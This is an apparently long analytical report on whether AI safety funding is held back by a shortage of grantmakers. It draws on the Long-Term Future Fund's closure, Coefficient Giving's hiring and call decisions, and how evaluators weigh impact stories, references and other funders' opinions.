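Grants outside the usual categories also take longer. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that many grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy took disproportionate time because they were legally complex. Even a simple grant requires a fixed amount of paperwork. The charity that handled the fund's payments preferred not to make grants below about $2,000.

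Large funders therefore have good reason to avoid small requests. Lundin writes that, at their scale, it is rarely practical to evaluate small grants or reply within weeks. Coefficient Giving said in its call for AI governance proposals that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally be supported by other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. This policy saved Coefficient Giving time, but it left the work that takes the most time per dollar to a fund with a much smaller staff.

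A small grant still takes less time to evaluate than a large one. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, replied to Bergal that new organisations with large budgets and projects with novel theories of change took particularly long to evaluate. Managers with little time therefore tended to fund individuals and to rely more on Open Philanthropy's judgement. In the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread, Habryka said in 2020 that the fund's process worked well for small projects, but that the fund lacked the staff to hold a new organisation accountable once the organisation was spending $1 million a year.

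According to one answer in the same thread, the fund would ideally have advised and monitored about 10% of applicants more closely, especially organisations that depended on it for much of their budget. In around a third of those cases, the fund turned the project down because fund managers were unexcited by the project's current direction, though they thought a more closely involved funder might do well to support it.

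### Part-time managers and rolling applications

When the fund ran three rounds a year, managers could set aside a few busy weeks for each one. Rolling applications arrived at about 17 a week in 2022 and early 2023, each with its own deadline, so managers had to put in steady hours every week. This is difficult for people with demanding jobs elsewhere. Bergal adds that the managers had no formal line manager at the fund, so nobody could count on them to work reliable hours.

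The fund already had automatic deadline notifications, but they did not solve the problem. Zhang suspected that missing one deadline made the next easier to ignore. The work also became harder after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, because more people applied and less money was available.

Bergal still thought rolling applications had made the fund considerably more useful. Some good projects could not wait for a round, and other funders either had fixed rounds or supported a narrower range of work. Going back to rounds would have made the managers' weeks easier to plan, but the fund would have lost some of those projects. One participant in Zhang's thread thought the fund should return to rounds if it could not hire a full-time chair within a few months.

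Part-time work causes fewer problems when evaluators can choose their own cases. Joel Becker asked Bergal why the Long-Term Future Fund struggled to recruit when Manifund and FTX's philanthropic fund had found part-time grantmakers easily. Bergal answered that regrantors make the grants they are most excited about, when it suits them, while the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had to deal with whatever arrived. Adam Gleave, for instance, had left the fund but was working as a Manifund regrantor. Bergal considered turning the fund into a group of regrantors, but expected them to miss many good projects that came in through the open form.

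### The chair as the limit

The chair assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked decisions that a manager had made alone. If each check took half an hour, 878 applications would take 439 hours a year, or almost ten hours a week for 45 weeks. Bergal, the chair, also worked at Open Philanthropy. More managers could have done more first evaluations, but the chair would still have had to check them all.

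New managers could make the shortage worse. Bergal found that an application took more of the chair's time when its evaluator had joined recently. Weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent projects or missed a serious risk. Bergal could not easily detect these mistakes from a summary, so the only safe course was to read the whole application again.

Becker suggested training junior evaluators to recognise risks and letting them approve low-risk grants alone, so that a senior colleague would see only the riskier ones. This would have saved much of the chair's time if junior evaluators could reliably tell which grants were risky. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, doubted they could. Parikh had seen experienced managers judge quite a few grants to be harmful that others had considered merely borderline. Parikh did become keener to create junior positions, but with more people to manage them.

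Replacing the part-time chair with a full-time one would have added fewer than 1,800 hours of evaluation a year, because the job includes other work. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang 2023) describes an imaginary day in the job. The chair works about eight hours and spends two hours and twenty minutes of that evaluating, discussing and voting on applications. The rest goes to email, a complaint about a grantee, a donor and possible changes to the evaluation process. One urgent and fairly complicated research proposal gets 40 minutes, because its main evaluator is on holiday and the chair has to work from that person's notes.

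### Full-time teams and the paused call for proposals

Full-time staff don't have to fit grants around another job, but they can still be short of time. In 2023, when Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants, a grantmaker there warned readers of Zhang's thread not to assume a project was poor just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

Open Philanthropy's team for building the longtermist community, which works to reduce risks to the long-term future, was larger. A participant in the thread guessed that seven or eight full-time staff made 350 to 450 grants a year, or about 44 to 64 each. The Long-Term Future Fund made around 170 grants per full-time equivalent. The same person expected that if most of the fund's grantees applied to Open Philanthropy instead, they would wait many months or hear that it had no time to evaluate them.

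Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals shows how a much larger team limits the time it spends on applications. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which they could fill in within an hour. Staff aimed to answer it within three weeks, and to answer any full proposal within three weeks of receiving it, before any detailed investigation began. They planned to give no feedback on most expressions of interest. They hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but warned that they might have to pause it if there were too few of them to evaluate the applications.

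Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 to free staff for active grantmaking. It still expected to give more money to AI governance that year than before, and to open similar calls later, so the constraint was staff time rather than money or interest in the subject.

Coefficient Giving made this choice because applicants were not proposing much of the work it wanted. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. Active grantmaking can fill those gaps, but Muehlhauser writes that it takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. He would have preferred to have enough staff for both active grantmaking and applications.

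The shortage has affected people with good proposals too. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might well have met the funding bar get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Muehlhauser says that some existing grantees were waiting for staff to consider renewing or expanding their grants, and that the team could not investigate every new claim of a funding gap every few months. Both were trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, which gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage, but they also saw the backlog first-hand, and their accounts agree. We know from them that some applicants lost a grant or waited too long for an answer because of a lack of staff, but neither says how many.

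## Is the shortage of grantmakers the real limit?

A lack of grantmakers holds back AI safety funding, but funders can partly ease the shortage without hiring anyone. Hiring more grantmakers would help a great deal only if they can create good projects as well as choose among those proposed to them. Funders believe grantmakers can do this, but have published little evidence for it.

### The case for hiring

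Muehlhauser argued that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back AI safety in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which he posted in May 2026 to recruit for Coefficient Giving. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, through grants and investments, but only a tiny number of advisers could find and vet funding opportunities. He said that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, the $30 million or more that person would have moved in their first year would usually sit in an account for another year. He added that when a strong candidate declined an offer, the position often stayed empty.

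Muehlhauser's team had also come to expect transformative AI sooner, and was turning to active grantmaking to fill gaps it thought critical. He wanted, for example, a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for checking compliance with AI agreements. Active grantmaking takes the most staff time per dollar, so part of the shortage comes from Coefficient Giving's own decision to do more of it.

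The $30 million is believable as an average, since Coefficient Giving expects to give about $23 million in 2026 for each member of its AI grant teams. But an average doesn't show how much one more person would add. If the existing staff would have given away the whole budget anyway, most of the money a new colleague granted would have gone out without her. Muehlhauser's argument holds only if money is sitting unspent because nobody has time to investigate grants, and several people who replied to his post doubted that.

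### Why known organisations stay short of money

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's standards. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Palisade, study dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI models. The other two are MATS, a training programme, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Alexander offered the list as a quick illustration, but the five grants would total $50 million, more than the minimum Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move in a year.

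Alexander added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators spend a month or two investigating and then move millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and he wanted to know so he could stop supporting it.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. Some grantees want to depend less on Coefficient Giving and are looking for other donors, whose money is scarcer. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar. Others are waiting in the backlog of renewals and new requests. Only the backlog comes from a lack of staff, so a funding gap at a respected organisation is weak evidence that the field needs more grantmakers.

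Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. The disagreement was mainly about how much more they should get. Coefficient Giving has since moved somewhat towards Alexander's position. In September 2026, it described encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, including for computing and higher salaries. The large renewals for Redwood Research and Epoch AI followed that approach.

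Muehlhauser also said he had information that made him pessimistic about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen differently. Larks, a commenter, suggested that Coefficient Giving share some of what it knew with the fund. That could be awkward where the information is confidential, but it would let the fund's evaluators use existing investigations.

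### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch used a rough calculation to question whether grantmakers are in short supply. Extending McAleese's estimates of the field's size, Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organisations. That seemed a light load to Abramovitch, especially since well-known grantees should need little review when they renew. In addition, many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and never apply for a grant.

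A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the 1,400 figure was probably too low, because McAleese's estimates had missed some company staff and academics. The grantmaker thought it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The grantmaker added that renewals can take time for good reasons. For example, one colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, and Heron then started programmes to address them.

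Abramovitch was not persuaded, arguing that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must carry some information. If there were one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers should plainly do something else. Comparing grantmakers with everyone who might work on AI safety if funded would justify endless hiring, because that group is almost unlimited. A team with more money than good projects might also conclude that some of its members should leave to run projects themselves.

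The last point is serious, but the ratio of 28 is much weaker evidence, because it counts people who have jobs in the field, while grantmakers spend much of their time on applications they don't fund. At grantmaking.ai, there were about 17 unfunded applications for every funded project. When a reader suggested a similar ratio of 20 to 1, Hazell objected that the number of workers depends on how many grants the grantmakers have time to make.

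Hazell estimated from archived staff lists that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew between 2 and 2.5 times from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled in 2025 alone. Money has been growing faster than staff, but this would be a problem only if each grantmaker could not handle larger sums.

### Lighter checks and larger grants

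Grantmakers can handle larger sums if they investigate less. Buhl, who has done some work helping new organisations start, had the impression that Coefficient Giving's staff spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views on each grant. Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't relax that standard before hiring more people. Hazell, who had left Coefficient Giving by then, replied that as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

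Coefficient Giving confirmed in September that it had shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

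In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025. Its staff can't have grown twelvefold, so most of the rise must come from larger grants and quicker decisions. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. This is the best evidence against a simple shortage of people, since it means a funder can give far more money without adding staff in proportion.

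However, August may have been an unusual month, and it's too early to tell whether the shorter investigations let weak projects through. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main limit on its impact. Large grants work best for people whose record a funder already knows. They don't help a project that has no founder. The researcher who wants $60,000 to train probes benefits only if someone uses the hours saved to read proposals like hers.

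### Over 1,500 applications

Coefficient Giving's hiring drew the angriest replies. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because of "insufficient applications". In June, a rejected applicant posted an email from Coefficient Giving that put the number of applications at over 1,500. The round covered biosecurity as well as AI. The email did not give the number of hires, so we don't know whether any posts stayed empty this time. But Muehlhauser had written that his organisation routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned, and commenters asked how that could happen with so many applicants.

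Both statements can be true if few applicants are suitable. According to the email, the candidates who stood out had experience in AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field, proposed strong projects and reasoned well in a short assignment. The pool is smaller still for technical posts. Mendel (2025) explained in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, most of whom don't want to stop doing research. No other candidate was left when Mendel got an offer in 2024.

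Critics replied that if an unfilled grantmaking job leaves tens of millions of dollars idle, a somewhat weaker grantmaker must be better than none. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is scarce too. Robi Rahman suggested hiring more managers. Hazell had already explained under an earlier post that this is hard because the field has few experienced people who can manage others and build a team. He also thought a grantmaker's mistakes were harder to catch than a researcher's. A colleague can review a paper before it comes out, but a busy manager can't easily check a judgement about whether to trust an applicant with $2 million.

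Mendel worried about "diffuse long-term negative effects" from seriously lowering the hiring bar but admitted that the team might be making the wrong tradeoff. Hazell thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

The high bar makes sense if a weak grantmaker takes up more of her managers' time than she saves, or makes bad grants that nobody catches. The Long-Term Future Fund had both problems with some of its newer fund managers. A funder that reasons this way lacks people whose judgement it trusts, and managers to supervise the rest. It can't also claim to be mainly short of hours, because some of the 1,500 applicants could supply those.

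Alexander complained that appeals for more grantmakers lead thousands of capable people to spend time on applications with little chance of success, and no longer urges friends to apply. Muehlhauser replied that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and that several members of his team had joined that way and directed large sums within 18 months. But he could hire only a limited number of them before he needed more managers.

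### Scarce or plentiful money and applicants

In July 2026, Aaron Scher asked when a grantmaking organisation would ever say it had enough staff, since almost everyone thinks they need more capacity. He described four situations, in which money and strong applicants are each either scarce or plentiful.

| Money | Strong applicants | What Scher thought it implied for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Many | Grantmakers must choose carefully, but the field may not need many of them |
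| Plentiful | Many | A lowish bar would do, though more staff could screen out harmful projects and handle the greater demand |
| Scarce | Few | Grantmakers should do direct work, or perhaps raise money |
| Plentiful | Few | Unclear: perhaps stop hiring and move staff into direct work |

Scher thought AI safety in 2026 was closest to the last row. Coefficient Giving has more money than it has obviously strong applicants to fund, so it has been trying to create the projects it wants.

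A commenter, Jay K, thought that the second row might fit better and that Scher underrated the need for staff there. A funder with many strong applicants still can't simply approve most of them, because each grant has to fit the donor's purposes and avoid damaging the donor's reputation. The legal and operational work also grows with the number of grants, whatever their size. Jay K agreed with Scher that the right response in the last row was unclear.

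The field seems to be in both situations at once. The good proposals that Hazell saw fail for lack of staff time fit the second row. The gaps that Muehlhauser listed in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, such as AI policy work in neglected countries or better tracking of AI incidents, fit the last row. Popular kinds of work can attract more good proposals than a funder can read, while other kinds attract none. Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call to make time for active grantmaking, giving up some of the proposals that Hazell had worried about in order to pursue the missing projects.

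Whether that was wise depends on how well active grantmaking works. A new grantmaker might spend a year looking for founders and persuade two capable people to start organisations that would not otherwise exist. Money alone could not have done that, and in that case the shortage of projects is partly due to a shortage of grantmakers like her. If she instead finds nobody, or draws founders away from equally useful safety work, she would have helped the field more by doing research. Scher expected active grantmaking to be very hard, because most fieldbuilding is, and leaned towards putting more money into ordinary training and fieldbuilding programmes.

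### Evidence that active grantmaking works

In the same appeal for founders, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had practised active grantmaking several times, "to (I think) great success", but he named no cases. In the later hiring post, he said much of the success came from finding founders outside the team's own networks. Hazell says many of the most impressive results he knows of are sensitive, so he asks readers to take them on trust. He suggests that people considering the job ask grantmakers for examples in private. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but outsiders have to judge from a handful of public examples.

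MATS, the most famous of them, is instead a good argument for small, early bets on promising students. Students thought of the programme themselves, and Open Philanthropy backed it. The link to the first grant is also looser in the public record than Berger's anecdote suggests. The matching entry is Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, a December 2019 grant for student education about catastrophic risks in general. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants for the MATS programme by name, totalling $195,000, only after an earlier round of support in May 2021.

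Theorem, a company that develops software for proving that programs behave correctly, is a closer match. According to Mendel, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing time to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger and, after more conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, gave the pair $1 million. They founded Theorem and later raised money at one of the highest valuations in their group at the start-up programme Y Combinator. Both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant, which is good evidence that a grantmaker can change what people attempt. However, Gross came to Mendel with a request, and investors' enthusiasm for a company doesn't show that it makes AI safer.

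Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving described another case to 80,000 Hours. Two researchers were leaving a major AI lab and had other offers, but seed money from Coefficient Giving let them start an organisation instead. Brewer thought the grant would probably not have happened with fewer grantmakers or a slower decision. If she is right, the grant depended on staff time, though as before, the founders were already looking for something to do.

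Mendel also makes the broadest claim. The technical team tripled its headcount in a year and made roughly three times as many grants, and it believed that each dollar did about as much good as before. If so, the extra staff were not simply funding weaker and weaker proposals. But the team was judging its own recent work in a post meant to attract applicants, and most of those grants were too new to have produced much.

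These examples are all successes that grantmakers chose to report. Nobody has published the failures, such as projects for which a funder searched for months without finding a founder, or new organisations that closed after a year. Buhl found it hard to convey a vision and to find a talented person who wasn't already doing something equally good. Coefficient Giving has ten years of grants it could examine. It could list every project it tried to start, the staff time each one took, and what the founder would otherwise have done, then compare the results with those of unsolicited applications.

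Public evidence suggests that grantmakers can expand a capable person's project or help it start sooner. There is much less evidence that they can create a worthwhile organisation when they have identified a gap in the field but have no founder. Most of the new staff time on Muehlhauser's team is meant for creating organisations in this way and for the strategy behind that work.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

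Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the 11 August 2026 announcement of the fund's closure, he argues that the greater need is for people who notice important ideas that others underrate and then act on them quickly.

Parikh thinks full-time grantmaking is poor preparation for this because full-time grantmakers have little contact with the daily reality of running an organisation or doing technical work. They rarely understand any area deeply unless they spent many years in it first, so they struggle to back ideas that most people overlook or look down on. Past commitments make it harder for them to change course, and they have to seek out information that somebody running a project can't avoid. This is why the fund relied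 on part-time managers with other jobs.

Those other jobs were also part of the reason for closing. Parikh and other managers had work that seemed more valuable, such as Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had recently started. The fund also belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which bore the legal and reputational risk of the fund's grants. The unusual grants that Parikh liked best were often the riskiest, and over time he began to decide what to consider partly by what the charity could handle. He thought its caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it. More evaluators would not have solved this problem, because each unusual grant would still have needed the same legal work.

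Parikh is giving his own view, and as a fund manager who prefers part-time grantmaking, he is not a neutral judge of it. Nobody seems to have compared how grants made by part-time and full-time staff turned out.

Parikh now advises the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund's managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, and gave the new fund roughly $0.9 million to start. The new fund took a different name because the old one's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people, which a new team had yet to match.

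Lundin expects most grants to be under $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. Like Muehlhauser, he thinks the field is short of organisations and founders, but Muehlhauser would use staff time to search for founders, while Lundin would use it to answer them promptly. Many people don't start anything because they would face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job. A quick, reliable first grant of $25,000 might be enough for some of them to try, without a funder having to find them first. Both approaches need more grantmakers, and it will take a few years of results to tell which needs them more.

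### Hours, managers, projects and judgement

"Bottlenecked on grantmakers" can describe four different shortages, and they call for different remedies.

Evaluator hours are short when a good proposal waits because nobody has read it. This clearly happens and is the easiest of the four to fix. Funders can shorten their vetting, as Coefficient Giving did, or hire junior staff for the simpler cases.

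Junior staff don't help if nobody can supervise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations in the field have written about hiring, found a similar imbalance in technical research, with plenty of young researchers arriving and too few senior people to guide them. Funders looking for managers are therefore probably competing with the research groups they fund, and each manager they hire may leave a gap at a grantee.

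A shortage of good projects, like the one Favaloro found in technical safety, would remain even if every funder had enough staff. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress" and offers a bounty for successful referrals. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) suggests letting one person design a project and another run it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, then helps find a leader and funders. If this works, people outside the funders could do much of the design work that makes active grantmaking slow.

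Judgement is short when evaluators have time but can't tell which projects are good. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. Another commenter on Mendel's post, who had criticised Coefficient Giving before, thought that most of its grantmakers didn't understand the hardest parts of alignment. The commenter guessed that one new grantmaker who did might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. An evaluator who doesn't know interpretability could spend thirty hours on the probe proposal instead of three and still be unable to tell whether a method that works on a small model is likely to work on a large one.

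## What do evaluators go by when they cannot check a project themselves?

An evaluator who can't tell whether a method will work has to rely on other evidence, such as the applicant's earlier work, reputation and explanation of how the project would have an impact. Grantmakers' accounts suggest that this explanation mostly determines which applications get a serious reading. After that, the evaluator's opinion of the applicant tends to matter more, and busy evaluators often adopt the opinion of people they know or of another funder.

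Almost everything in this section comes from the testimony of current and former grantmakers, supplemented by funders' published criteria. Nobody seems to have measured how much each kind of evidence evaluators use changes their decisions, or how well it predicts which projects will succeed.

### What each kind of evidence costs

The table starts with the evidence that takes the least of an evaluator's time. The times are rough guesses for a small grant, such as the $60,000 the researcher wants for her probes.

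| Evidence | Evaluator's time | How easily the applicant can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal knowledge | None, if the evaluator already has it | Hardly at all when applying |
| Impact story | Minutes | Very easily, since the applicant writes it |
| Another funder's verdict | A message or short conversation | Indirectly, because the other funder may have heard the same story |
| References | Up to half an hour each | Fairly easily, if the applicant chooses the referees |
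| Track record | An hour or so | Only by choosing which work to show |
| Call | About an hour with preparation | By preparing, though not for every question |
| Trial period | Several hours over some months | Mostly by doing the work well |

A busy evaluator has good reason to use personal knowledge of an applicant, because it takes no extra work to gather and the applicant can't easily produce it just for the application. But it doesn't help capable applicants the evaluator doesn't already know.

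According to *What's wrong with grantmaking*, an evaluator has to judge whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. Track record, references and personal knowledge mostly help with judging the applicant. An evaluator who doesn't know interpretability has little to go by in deciding whether an interpretability project is worth doing, except the case made for its impact and other people's opinions of that case.

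One commenter on that article doubted that references help much even with the second question. Referees have little incentive to be honest, and people who knew an applicant as a software engineer may have no idea whether she would make a good founder. The commenter thought funders should pay for work after it is finished, because finished work is much easier to judge. But this would not help a researcher who needs money to live on while doing the work.

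Trial periods give better evidence but take months. The ARM Fund's team made what amounted to a trial grant while at the Long-Term Future Fund, when it became the first to support Robert Miles's explainer videos about AI safety. Other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside academic papers and long blog posts, and the team made the grant partly to find out whether videos could work. It has kept funding the videos and reports that they have reached hundreds of thousands of new people. Audience size can at least be measured, but it doesn't show how much the videos reduced the risk from AI.

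### What funders say they look for

The ARM Fund lists a clear theory of change first among its criteria and track record second. It then considers whether the project can use more money well, whether it has a small chance of a very large success, what the fund would learn from it, how it would affect the field and whether it could do harm. The fund gives no weights, so the order doesn't show that the theory of change counts most. But most of the later criteria also require evaluators to guess the project's consequences, and the applicant's account is the natural place to start.

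The main published criteria for Coefficient Giving's AI governance call were theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and the size of the grant. A commenter on a later call for global health proposals (Coefficient Giving, 2026) noted that the first stage of the governance call had concentrated on the first three. Staff had only a short expression of interest at that stage, so they had to infer the theory of change and the applicant's judgement largely from the applicant's own writing.

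In another call, for projects that use AI to improve important decisions, Coefficient Giving planned to judge how likely each project was to succeed and how much impact it would have if it did. To judge the chance of success, it would look at the budget and plan, the team's expertise, and evidence such as publications or earlier products with many users. Evaluators can check much of that, but the impact of a successful project is harder to check in advance, so they have to rely on the applicant's account of it.

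Calls for technical proposals can set criteria that let an expert find serious faults on paper, before anyone spends money. When Open Philanthropy asked for new tests of AI systems' abilities, it required each test to be difficult enough, follow good scientific practice and have construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Evaluators had much less information in the 300-word expressions of interest for its broader technical call, through which it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months.

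### How much a convincing story tells an evaluator

In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022), the fund manager Linchuan Zhang writes that he would not have been surprised if the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected more than half of its applications at a first look because they had no plausible story for how they would improve the long-term future. When the fund seriously considered a project but turned it down, it was usually because the managers doubted the applicant's general ability or fit for that particular project. Zhang admits that poor vetting may explain some of those doubts.

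If Linch is right, a good story gets an application through the first reading but rarely wins the grant by itself. Using stories as a first filter would be sensible, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 20% of proposals are strong. An evaluator who can't check the methods finds the story convincing in 90% of the strong proposals and 60% of the weak ones. Out of 100 proposals, 18 of the 20 strong ones have a convincing story, and so do 48 of the 80 weak ones. The chance that a proposal with a convincing story is strong is therefore:

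18 ÷ (18 + 48) = 27%

A convincing story raises the chance that a proposal is strong only from 20% to 27%. An unconvincing story is more informative, because only 2 of the 34 proposals without a convincing one (6%) are strong. The evaluator could reject all 34 and lose only a tenth of the strong proposals, but almost three-quarters of the remaining 66 would be weak.

The result depends heavily on the share of weak proposals that have a convincing story. If that share were 20% instead of 60%, a proposal with a convincing story would have a 53% chance of being strong. If applicants learned what evaluators like to read and the share rose to 80%, the chance would be 22%, barely higher than before evaluators read the story.

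Linch thinks it is usually a mistake to investigate the remaining proposals for longer. Clearly good and clearly bad proposals don't need more time. Most of those in between would turn out to be just above or just below the funding bar, so a wrong decision does little harm. Longer investigation is worth considering when a project could be either very good or very harmful, but Linch expects that even then it will seldom show which.

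Linch acknowledges that this argument assumes evaluators can recognise the clear cases. It is weaker for technical work outside the evaluator's own field, where a project that repeats earlier work can look clearly good.

### Known people and other funders' opinions

Rebecca Kagan, the former Long-Term Future Fund manager who replied to Bergal's reflections, said that the fund's managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or guidance, and relied heavily on their personal networks and other people's impressions. As a result, applicants they already knew of were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found effective altruists and rationalists (members of a closely related community) to support, but was much less likely to notice promising people from outside. Kagan said this was common in effective altruist organisations, but that the shortage of time made it particularly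 severe at the fund.

New ideas were also at a disadvantage, because the fund's managers had little time to assess them and were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's view. If Open Philanthropy had misjudged an applicant, the fund might repeat the mistake, even though it was supposed to be a separate source of money.

Kagan left because of other duties after FTX collapsed, and stayed away partly out of scepticism about moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Kagan proposed hiring managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Kagan saw these decisions from the inside but gave no figures. We can't tell how much of the known applicants' advantage came from familiarity and how much from better proposals.

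Knowing an applicant can also give an evaluator useful information. Linch at first stayed out of decisions involving even a small conflict of interest, but concluded that this wasted too much knowledge, because the managers closest to an applicant often understood the work best. Linch would still withdraw from a decision about a romantic partner, very likely from one about an employer or housemate, and probably from one about a close friend. With other relationships, Linch would disclose the connection and take part.

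Asking other funders can also protect an evaluator from the winner's curse. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 post addressed to new grantmakers, explains that if others could have funded a project and chose not to, they may know something bad about it. The post recommends asking them why, though they may have to keep some reasons secret. Its author warns that many of its points come from reasoning rather than experience, but this one is easy to work through with the invented numbers.

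Suppose a second funder independently investigates the same proposals and approves 60% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones, regardless of how good the story is. For a proposal with a convincing story, approval by this funder raises the chance that the proposal is strong from 27% to 43%, while rejection lowers it from 27% to 18%.

But if the second funder approved the project only because it found the same story convincing, its approval adds no information and the chance is still 27%. An evaluator who hears only that Open Philanthropy liked an applicant can't know which of these happened. Rejections are also ambiguous, since some happen only because the funder lacks staff time. Coefficient Giving tells applicants to its global health call that it may pass promising proposals to other funders if it can't support them. A note explaining why it declined would be more useful to those funders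 than the decision alone.

### The dispute over formal scoring

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, suspended its work in 2025 after the main AI safety funders declined to support it. Its director then published a long critique arguing that these funders used informal, subjective judgement and applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications.

In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but questioned its political skill and lobbying record. It also said the project did not clear the bar for advocacy organisations of this legal type, which is especially high because donations to them are scarcer and get less favourable tax treatment. The letter contained no scores or benchmarks, and the director could not tell how Open Philanthropy had weighed its published criteria or whether it had used all of them. An evaluator at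 the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the group that he or she was not a Washington insider and had mainly relied on people who were.

The director had helped run grant rounds for homelessness services, in which independent judges awarded points for specific results. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to write similar scoring sheets, but would let them overrule the total if they explained why.

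Before publishing, he sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders. Several sent corrections, but he thought none affected his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no well-functioning fund has formal criteria, and that theirs deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another had once suggested comparing projects by how far each would reduce the probability of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right. A third grantmaker feared that advocates would chase whatever the funder counted, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

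The first reply is wrong as a general claim, because the homelessness rounds and many foundations use written scoring. The director had just lost his funding, and a letter without numbers doesn't prove that the funder made no careful assessment. Longview says it includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant to donors. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund also scored applications, as those at the ARM Fund do, but a single number doesn't show how a manager reached it. According to a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's April grants (2023), each manager could decide whether to attempt a numerical estimate.

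In the 2026 post for new grantmakers, the author reports putting numbers on projects whenever possible but thinks most people are right not to, because their estimates are often much worse than their intuition. A scoring sheet would still make evaluators consider the same questions for every applicant and show applicants what they had failed to demonstrate. But it would not verify an impact story, because points for a theory of change would depend on whether the judge believed it, unlike points for apartments, which a judge can count.

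### Why results are a poor check on technical grants

Evaluators could learn which kinds of evidence to trust by seeing which of their grants had worked, but in technical safety research the results that matter often arrive too late. At the end of the six-month probe project, its funder might know whether the probes worked on small models. It could take years to learn whether they work on large commercial systems and whether any company wants them. The researcher would ask for her next grant long before then.

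A project can also fail and still have been a good bet. If success would be valuable enough, the ARM Fund deliberately supports work that will probably fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder makes ten grants and believes that each has a 10% chance of a large success. The chance that all ten will fail is 35% if the funder is right, and 82% if the true chance of success is only 2% per grant. Ten failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the funder had been too optimistic.

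A failed project can still be useful. If a researcher shows carefully that a kind of probe can't detect sabotage, other teams can stop trying it. But nobody learns much if the probes failed because she trained them badly. An evaluator needs some technical knowledge to tell these outcomes apart, so one who couldn't check the proposal may also be unable to interpret the result.

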